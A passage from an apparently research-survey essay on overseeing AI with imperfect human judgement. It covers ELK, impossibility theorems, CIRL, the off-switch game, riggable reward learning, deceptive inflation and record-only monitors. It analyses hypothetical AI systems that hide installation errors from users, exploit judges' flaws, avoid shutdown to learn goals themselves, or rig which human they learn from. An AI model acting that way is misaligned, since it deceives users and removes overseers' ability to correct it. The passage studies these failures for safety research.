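Changing the training objective has a similar problem. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the situations that a human viewer would consider possible, so its answers vary a great deal but remain uninformative about the diamond.

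These counterexamples show that training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method that fails in a conceivable case, however unlikely. They thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. Their argument also shows that better decomposition alone would not guarantee this result, although Christiano had more reason than most to hope it would.

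### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem in a form that allows proofs. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the trials support a claim. D is the system's answer, and E is the evaluator's best guess at Y from the information she has. Training rewards agreement with her:

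U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise

An answer is *truthful* if it equals Y. It is *honest* if it is the value of Y that the system itself considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes a call that is honest but not truthful. A system is *robustly capable* on a set of circumstances if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question in training,

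most probable E given what the system sees ≠ most probable Y given what the system sees

Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evidence establishes that a claim about an early-stopped trial is unsupported, but also makes it 90% likely that the evaluator will call the claim supported. Answering "supported" then has an expected reward of 0.9, and answering "unsupported" has 0.1, so a robustly capable system answers "supported". An earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, implies that a system can be optimal across all changes of circumstance only if it has learned an accurate model of causes and effects. The system's best guess is therefore "unsupported", which makes its answer dishonest.

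The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet three conditions: the best policy depends on the circumstances, the system perceives its inputs correctly, and its answer affects nothing except the reward. The last condition rules out any influence on the evaluator's beliefs, so a circularity of standard is enough to produce the result without manipulation.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which someone has removed the 30 bad labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable in training, meaning that as far as the developers know it could produce any of them. Then it may produce an evaluation simulator. To prove this, Friedl and his co-authors compare a goal that rewards the best guess at the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator.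 In training, the same answers are optimal for both goals, so a system that pursues agreement everywhere passes training perfectly but gives wrong answers as soon as the evaluator starts making mistakes.

Theorem 5.1 is stronger because it holds for every system it covers, while Theorem 5.2 establishes only what may happen. But Theorem 5.1 covers only systems that earn the maximum possible reward, which real models do not. Theorem 5.2 gives no probability, so it is compatible with honest systems being the usual result. It also covers only indifferent methods, so it would not apply if a developer could read a network's internal computations and penalise simulators, or if the training method happened to favour direct translation. Friedl and colleagues suggest work on the first of these exceptions but offer no solution.

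They also simplify in ways that mostly make honesty easier. The system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the system always has something that corresponds to "diamond", and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. More encouragingly, the same framework implies that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback then rewards honesty, and the difficulty lies in questions for which nobody can give correct feedback.

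### Flaws that training finds unaided

One hope is that a judge who is more capable than the system and can see its reasoning will notice when it starts planning to deceive her. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objected in an online discussion with Christiano that there may be no such plan to notice.

Suppose a model's reasoning about an innocent topic happens to trigger a flaw in the judge's evaluation. The model gets a high reward, training strengthens that line of reasoning, and after many rounds the model exploits the flaw routinely. Its reasoning never includes a plan to fool anyone. The small models that learned to write "python" for a flawed checker probably learned it in much the same way. A judge who looks only for bad intentions will find none, because the search for her weaknesses happened in the training process.

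Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the concern was real and proposed watching the training process as well. Developers would save successive versions of the model. If a flaw of this kind takes at least r training steps to appear, an amplified copy of a still-trusted earlier version can inspect the versions that follow within r steps. If it detects an exploit developing, the developers would go back to a point just before it and retrain. The copy doesn't have to inspect every version. It can test the middle one and then keep halving the range, which takes about ten inspections for 1,000 versions. If an inspection is inconclusive, the developers can train for a more transparent version.

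Hubinger also expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model, so he thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model. Dai replied that an unintelligent search with enough computing power can eventually find every flaw. He also asked what "looking for attacks" would involve, and how anyone would know that the inspector could recognise every kind of attack. Hubinger conceded that this was the hard part and was still unsolved. On computing power, he answered that training is gradual, so there should always be a recent, trustworthy version of the model to do the inspecting. Dai doubted that this would last, because people can sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and jump straight to the end, and future training methods might do the same.

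Near the end of their exchange, Hubinger and Dai realised they had been discussing different schemes. Hubinger meant a model that learns its answers by imitating the amplified overseer, with a separate check that its workings are transparent, while Dai meant one that learns its answers by maximising the overseer's rating. Dai was much more optimistic about the imitating version, because the model could then game only the transparency check. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. Dai's objection therefore applies much more strongly to recursive reward modelling, which maximises an assisted person's rating, than to amplification in its 2018 form.

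### Knowing what the system knows

Part of Hubinger's reply relied on solving the problem of informed oversight, so that the judge would know what the system knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this problem formally. An overseer B wants an agent A to do well according to a measure U, and gives A a reward B(y) for producing y. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. A then cannot find an output that it expects B to overrate, so the best way to raise its reward is to raise U. The condition fails in the drug example because a model that has learned about early-stopped trials can predict when the reader will be too generous.

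A more intelligent overseer does not guarantee the condition. Suppose the task is to pick a number at random, and the agent picks 4,817. No overseer, however clever, can tell from the number alone whether the agent chose it at random or for some purpose of its own. She needs to know how the agent chose it. The LessWrong entry on *informed oversight* considers showing her the agent's thought process, and notes that she would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built.

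If the overseer gives a low rating to anything she doesn't understand, she loses useful actions such as the settings change. Dai suggested this might not matter, since amplification could make the agent more capable later. Christiano answered that by the time amplification lets her understand one such action, the AI will be proposing more advanced ones she doesn't understand.

The rule is also hard to apply, since any real action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't. Dai suggested that she ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. Christiano replied that when people devise a sophisticated plan, they usually understand why it works. There is no such assurance when an agent has searched through a great many plans for one that gets approval.

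The overseer needs to know the facts that the system relies on, but doesn't need to understand the system fully. Those facts could be a much shorter list than everything the system computes. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than working out a good line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no information that its user lacks.

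In a 2022 discussion published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano explained how he hoped to supply those facts. A planner and a supervisor would share one network and see the same data. Training would reward the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers about them. Gabriel Alfour, of Conjecture, asked how the supervisor could judge plans more complex and dangerous than any in training. Christiano asked in return why the planner should cope with such plans if the supervisor, with the same network and data, could not. This is a fair challenge, but a shared network doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will use every fact the planner relies on. Christiano said his own work concerned exactly the cases in which it does not, which is again the problem of the diamond and its reporter.

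### Approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepted much of this criticism in 2026 but still wanted an agent guided by approval. He rejects amplification because he thinks systems built that way would never be capable enough to matter much. He wants to keep the idea behind Hugh and Arthur, that an agent should judge each plan by what its overseer would think of it now.

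Byrnes takes two problems with this from the researcher Abram Demski, who had also distinguished the easy version of wireheading from the hard one. No actual person can rate every plan the agent considers. A single human considers several plans a second, or many millions a year, and useful AI work might require billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be represented in the AI's own internal terms. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and when the stand-in eventually disagrees with the person, the agent will follow the stand-in.

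The judge's competence also limits the system's. A person who rates results from outside can recognise a success that she couldn't have planned. But an imitation of her that rates ideas inside the agent's thinking can't usefully rate an idea that she wouldn't understand. An agent trying to invent new nanotechnology would constantly have such ideas.

Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the arrangement is at least possible. Suppose Arthur is a person called Alex, who admires Hugh and would love his approval, and that Hugh values honesty. Alex could get that approval by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, but he feels ashamed even considering it, because he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan. The imagined Hugh evaluates Alex's plans before Alex acts on them, which is the role Christiano wanted approval to play. Byrnes attributes the effect to an innate drive that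 he calls "Approval Reward", though this drive is only his hypothesis about the brain.

The analogy helps more with the second problem than with the first. Someone doing original physics can take pride in honesty that a childhood hero would have admired, even if the hero couldn't have understood the physics. This kind of approval concerns character, so the judge doesn't need to understand every technical idea, but the agent would then need some other way to tell whether its physics is any good. Human pride gives little reassurance that the stand-in will match the person. Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, whether or not Hugh values it, and a commenter pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval when it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes says that he has no plan for building such an agent and doesn't know whether either problem has a solution.

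### Students that outdo their teachers

All these arguments assume that a system trained on a flawed judge will learn the flaws, and the best reply is that it often doesn't. In 2024, Burns and colleagues reported that a stronger model trained only on a weaker model's labels can be more accurate than the weaker model, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak model stands in for the human judge, and the strong one for an AI more capable than its judge.

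Later theory explains part of the effect, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple class of learners. A student copies the errors of its teacher that it is able to represent and filters out the rest. For a student that finds the closest fit to the labels within a fixed set of linear patterns, the average squared error is

student's error = A + (the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent)

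where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. These figures come out if A is 2 and the teacher's error has a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can represent only the small part ends up at 2 + 1 = 3 and beats its teacher. One that can represent only the large part ends up at 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse. The teacher's accuracy is the same in both worlds, so accuracy alone doesn't show what a student will learn from a teacher.

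The formula also explains how weak-to-strong generalisation fits with Theorem 5.1. A student that can represent everything would make no error with perfect labels, so A is 0, but it also filters out none of the teacher's error, so its own error is 5, the same as the teacher's. The robustly capable system in the theorem is like this student. A student can improve on its teacher only if something limits how closely it fits the labels, whether that is what it can represent or how long it trains. Schonfeld and Wisnia found something similar with random errors. Reducing a network's capacity improved accuracy on 93% of their 30 datasets when 40% of the labels were wrong, and gave no reliable advantage when the labels were clean. Reducing it too far made accuracy worse.

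Whether the student learns a human error therefore depends on whether it can represent that error. If the reader of the drug summaries is more generous after lunch, and the model doesn't see the time of day, the model can't learn that habit. But it can learn her mistake about early-stopped trials, because any model able to summarise trials can tell which ones stopped early. More capable models will be able to represent more of their judges' mistakes, so filtering will be less dependable in exactly the cases that worry the sceptics. A model may still filter errors for reasons that this theory doesn't cover. Li and Cai study linear learners, such as a final layer trained on top of a fixed network, and their formulas don't apply to fine-tuning a whole language model.

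Even for linear learners, nobody can tell from the teachers' labels alone whether a student will be more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai construct two worlds that have the same inputs, labels from two teachers and trained students, but differ in the truth. In one world, training on the first teacher's labels raises the squared error from the teacher's 3.25 to the student's 4.25. In the other, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. Any method that uses only what the two worlds share must be wrong about whether training helps at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it has. It also can't determine which teacher the student should rely on more.

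The missing information can be small. To weight five teachers, developers need to estimate at most four unknown numbers, however large the student is, and they can do this with a limited number of correct labels. But they have to establish that those labels are correct by some means other than the teachers' agreement.

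## The case for treating judgement as evidence, not as reward

A third group of researchers wants a system to interpret human judgements instead of trying to match them. On this view, a rating is evidence about what someone wants, and that person's knowledge is incomplete. The system should work out what the rating indicates before acting on it.

Suppose the reader of the drug summaries marks every claim that rests on an early-stopped trial as supported, whether or not it is, and judges other claims correctly 98% of the time. Suppose also that half of the claims of each kind are in fact supported. Bayes's rule gives the weight that her label deserves:

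P(supported | her label) = P(her label | supported) × P(supported) / P(her label)

When she judges an ordinary claim "supported", the probability that it is supported rises from 50% to 98%. For a claim about an early-stopped trial, the probability stays at 50%, because she would have called the claim supported whether or not it was. An evaluation simulator has learned how she makes such mistakes. A system could use the same information to correct for them, but only if it could identify which of her habits are mistakes.

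### A game in which only the person knows the goal

The idea grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. The first is that the robot adopts the person's goals as its own, so a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person's reward function, whatever it turns out to be. The second is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who stops to explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

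In the alternative known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game with a shared reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on both players' actions, and on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Since both receive the human's reward, both gain when the robot learns about θ from the human, so they have reason to teach and learn without being told to.

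In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips, and acting alone she would make two of them. A robot that expects her to act as if alone, and starts with no information about θ, learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8 units. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 units on her own turn. A robot that interprets this as a sign of a weak preference makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51 units.

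Her choice to make one of each is informative only because she would have made two of a kind if she had a stronger preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's inference depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with other preferences. Likewise, even a sincere rating of six carries no information if the rater gives everything a six.

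Later work calls such problems *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes them as a replacement for RLHF, arguing that RLHF rewards highly rated single replies and so discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, performance depends on what the user wants, not on the feedback, which removes the incentive to deceive. But the assistant needs a model that predicts how people respond to its actions. The models in earlier work often differed significantly from real people, and an assistant with a poor model will misread people's feedback even if it is trying to do what they want.

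### Why uncertainty gives a reason to ask

A system that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

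Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose a household robot is about to clear out its owner's study. It estimates an 80% chance that she would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it would throw away papers she needs, which is worth −20. Clearing the study without asking has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If she always decides correctly, asking is worth 8, because she lets the robot go ahead when she would be pleased and stops it when it would throw away papers she needs. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, which is still more than 4.

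If the robot is instead 99.9% sure that she would be pleased, acting is worth 9.97 and asking an owner who never errs is worth 9.99, so asking gains almost nothing. Asking an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth only 8.99, so the robot goes ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value does best by waiting only if the person is rational. They don't regard going ahead without the person as always a defect, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch.

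They model human error as noise that mostly affects unimportant decisions. Systematic error changes the calculation. If the owner has forgotten that the papers are in the study, she will allow the clear-out in both cases. Her permission then gives the robot no information, so asking is worth 4 and the robot gains nothing by it.

### When the system thinks it has learned enough

The best-known objection is that an AI that defers to humans only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented CIRL.

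Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that is unsure which of three goals is right and has begun to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and infers that the right goal is the second or the third. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40 by either standard, while the programmers, who know which is right, would score 60 without the AI's help. Shutting down then beats compromising, even if the AI is much more capable than they are. But the AI could score higher still, say 90, by avoiding shutdown, studying the programmers until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal.

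Making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. The AI has a reason to defer only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to defer and will maximise the average of the goals it can't tell apart. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the inventors of the off-switch game had seen part of the problem, which is that an agent with other sources for the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

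Defenders can answer that an AI which really has learned what people want is right to carry on. Arbital accepts that developers could let the AI learn and then trust it if they knew how to choose starting assumptions that reliably led to the right values. The danger comes from starting assumptions that lead to the wrong ones. Suppose the household robot's prior assigns zero probability to sentimental value mattering. Bayes's rule can never raise a probability from zero, so when the owner protests about her old letters, the robot has to explain the protest in some other way, perhaps as confusion.

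*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors of this kind remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should under four conditions. Two of these are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore more useful while a system is learning than as a permanent safeguard, and it protects people least when the system is confident but wrong.

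### A learner that chooses whom to ask

A system that learns its goal while acting on it may also steer the learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, formalised this by defining a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the history h of the agent's actions and observations.

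A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ stands for a possible environment, the process then has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every μ

A reward-learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot push the result in a direction it can predict. Formally, the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

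Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a fixed fact has the same expected value however one investigates it. The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, but constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments and some odd reward functions.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as the goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the goal is banking, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, so the child gains more if the answer is "banker". If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals an existing fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently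 of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Suppose also that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both standards, perhaps because she lives further away.

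| The child asks | Value by the banker's standard | Value by the doctor's standard | Standard the child adopts | Value the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

A child who maximises the value of whatever goal results will ask the mother, because that yields 9 rather than 1, even though asking the father is better by either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss by every standard. They also prove that any riggable process leads to such a loss for at least one relabelling of its reward functions.

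An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its side loses. With or without the reversal, there is a 50% chance that the goal is for white to win and a 50% chance that it is for black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

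The simulations placed the child's problem on a small grid and subtracted 0.1 for each move. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it counted both careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the banker's money for a nominal value of 4.9. Judged by the answer both parents would have given, it got −0.1. In another version, each parent was equally likely to say either career, and the mother's answer was the correct one. The agent asked the father because he was closer. It estimated an expected value of 5.2 but achieved 2.45, while an agent that asked the mother got 5.0.

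To fix this, they define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that won't change what the person would have written. In the simulations, the pathological behaviour disappeared when they defined the goal as the one the agent would have learned by walking straight to the mother.

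A system trained on ratings could rig them by asking lenient raters or by phrasing its questions to get the easy answer. A CIRL robot with a correct model of the human has no incentive to do this, because θ is fixed before the game begins. If it can already predict that the mother will say "banker", her answer gives it no new information. This protection requires the goal to be settled in advance, which leaves out preferences that change through use of the system. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers who want to keep correcting the process therefore have to accept some risk that the system will influence the corrections.

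### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a person whose goals are fixed and clear may misjudge a system's work because she can't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the formula behind RLHF to cover this. The usual formula assumes that the chance of preferring one sequence of events to another depends on the difference in their true value, G. In their version, the person sees only some observations o, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the average values under that belief:

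P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β × (E[G | her belief after o] − E[G | her belief after o′]))

Here β sets how consistently she picks the option she thinks is better. If developers collect comparisons from her and run ordinary RLHF, the system learns to maximise how good its work looks to her.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. The user reads a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user loses time finding out. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. Half of all attempts fail. An empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. The user thinks there is only a 10% chance that it hid one, so she values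 an empty log at −0.6.

If the assistant installs openly, the user values the results at (5 − 5) / 2 = 0 on average, which is their true value. If it hides errors, she values them at (5 − 0.6) / 2 = 2.2 on average, but their true value is (5 − 6) / 2 = −0.5. RLHF therefore trains it to hide errors. If the user had put the probability that an empty log meant a hidden failure above 5/6, she would have valued the log below −5, and RLHF would have trained the assistant to install openly.

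Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the best policy, it makes the person overestimate the results more on average and also looks better to her. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which a system reduces her underestimation but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their software example, an overly suspicious user takes an empty log to mean that nothing happened, so the assistant fills it with detail she would rather not read.

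They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if events fully determine the observations, the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the policy that is truly best does not look optimal. Like the flaws that worried Wei Dai, these failures can occur without any plan to deceive.

Even an assistant that wants exactly what a person wants may have reason to restrict what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three such reasons in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. First, the assistant may have private information that it can convey only by changing her observations. Second, it may hide something to learn her preferences, for example by concealing the prices of two coats so that her choice reveals which one she likes. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays the game optimally.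 Third, she may make more mistakes with complete information than with a simpler picture.

A user who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones, because she can allow for what the assistant hides. In practice, few users know an assistant's policy that well, so a system that treats judgement as evidence can still affect the judgements it learns from, even without any conflict of goals.

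### Correcting for what the judge believes

If the developers know what the user believes when she sees an empty log, they can look for values that would explain her choices given those beliefs, instead of assuming that she saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of her beliefs, her choices determine G up to an irrelevant constant and an *ambiguity* that may matter. The ambiguity consists of every change to G that some reward function could produce and that leaves the average of G under her beliefs the same after every observation.

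The software example is ambiguous in this way because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant included the command that hides errors. Suppose that after a success the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. Her choices then reveal only the average of their values. If the average is 5, both successes may be worth 5, or success without the command may be worth −5 and success with it 15. A system that settles on the second explanation will keep adding the command, even if its model of her beliefs is perfect. In some problems, some explanations that fit her feedback would lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

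In a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues tried four versions of the software problem with a simulated human whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of these to luck, because their theory predicted a remaining ambiguity. Nobody will ever know a real person's beliefs exactly, but they also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

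A person thinks about a computer's state in terms of a few features, such as whether the program works, rather than every detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that developers don't need to know her exact features if their own model *covers* hers, meaning it can express her concepts and beliefs as weighted sums of its own. If the model is also *complete*, meaning no ambiguity remains, her feedback determines the true values.

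The two conditions conflict. A richer model is more likely to cover the person's own, but it also allows more explanations of her feedback. In one example from the 2025 work, she sees a robotic hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, but only from below. She wants the hand to press when it is over the button. Suppose the developers assume that only presses can earn reward, and that she doesn't care which way round the scene is. Her feedback then determines how much she values a press in every position. Without the second assumption, a reward function could add 1 for a press in one position and subtract 1 for a press in its mirror image. The two positions look the same from below, so these changes cancel in her beliefs, and no feedback from her could rule them out.

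The assumption about orientation is reasonable, but it came from the developers, not from her feedback. In the extreme case, a model that allowed only the correct reward function would leave no ambiguity, but it would presuppose the answer. The 2025 work suggests representing people's concepts and beliefs with large pretrained models, which may already have learned something close to both. This is a preliminary proposal for later experiments. Correcting the judge would then depend on a model trained largely on human writing, which is a mild circularity of assistance.

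### Goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

All of these corrections require some account of how people go wrong, and it would be convenient if a system could learn that from behaviour too. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that it can't without further assumptions. They describe the problem as "decomposing" a person's policy, but this has nothing to do with splitting a task into subtasks. They mean separating what someone does into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour if

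p(R) = π

where π is the policy she follows. For any reward function whatever, some planner makes the pair fit.

Three simple pairs of preferences and planner always fit a person's behaviour. In the first, she wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner carries it out perfectly. In the third, she wants to avoid everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst available action. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another that fits equally well. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and choose moves badly, or want to lose and choose moves that achieve it.

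More observation doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the system can predict everything the person will do. People usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a fitting pair can produce her policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines then turn the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs, so the programs for those pairs are always close to the shortest. The mirror image of the sensible pair needs only two changes of sign, so its program is about as short as the original's.

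The sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias operates in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is an argument and not a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. But the reversed pair is a problem on its own, because a system that can't distinguish someone's values from their opposite has no basis for acting on either.

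People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

### Whether the assumptions bring the circle back

The drug reader called 30 unsupported claims supported. One explanation is that she wants accurate labels but doesn't know that trials which stop early exaggerate a drug's benefit. Another is that she wants such trials taken at face value, and labelled every claim as she intended. Both explanations predict all 1,000 labels. If the system initially assigns the first explanation nine times the probability of the second, the odds are still nine to one after it has processed every label, so its conclusion about those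 30 claims comes entirely from its starting assumption.

Someone could explain early stopping to her and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, most people would conclude that the original labels were mistakes. This assumes that she judges better when she knows more, and that the explanation informed her and didn't just persuade her. Her own account of which judgements were mistakes may not settle the question, because, as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, people's assessments of their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

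This is an indirect circularity of standard, since human judgement decides what counts as an error in human judgement. It does less damage than using judgements directly as reward, where every mistake the judge makes goes into the signal. An assumption such as "informed judgements are better than uninformed ones" is explicit and covers many cases at once, and people can criticise it without going through each rating. Approval by a more thoughtful overseer depends on much the same assumption, because Christiano's amplified judge is useful only if more time and help improve her judgement.

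Researchers can also test the assumption about the drug claims by comparing trials that stopped early with others that ran to completion. The size of the exaggeration doesn't depend on what the reader thinks. A similar test of an assumption about what she ultimately values would need a fact about her values that is independent of anyone's judgement, and whether such facts exist is disputed.

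## The case for a reference outside the judge

The reader of the drug summaries can compare trials that stopped early with trials that ran to completion, and learn something that no study of her own ratings would reveal. A fourth group of researchers thinks every loop of judgement needs this kind of outside information. More careful judging and better interpretation of judgements use only what is already in the loop, which these researchers think is sometimes not enough.

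### What a record cannot settle

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof about a system that pursues a goal someone has set and records every input, internal state, output and log it can read. A monitor reads the record and reports whether the system has drifted from the goal. An *anchor* is any point at which information or judgement from outside the record enters.

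Their Proposition 1 concerns two possible runs that leave identical records, although the system drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record gets the same input from both runs, so it must give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, and neither does using a better one, because the proof applies to any method of reaching a verdict from that record.

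A bibliography entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether the work exists or a language model invented it. Readers can't tell which from the citing paper alone, but they can find out by searching the literature. Li and colleagues mention an audit of the biomedical literature, which found invented references in roughly one of every 277 papers in early 2026. In another of their examples, a coding agent has to update service A and reaches it through an alias. If the alias points to service B without the agent knowing, and B returns the same responses as A would, the agent's logs will look the same as if it had updated A.

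Outside information helps only if it distinguishes a system that has drifted from one that hasn't. Li and colleagues show that a correct verdict is possible exactly when no two runs with the same record and added information differ in whether the system drifted. A second opinion on the drug summary fails this test if it comes from a model that has read only the summary, however independent that model is. An opinion from someone who has looked up the trials may pass.

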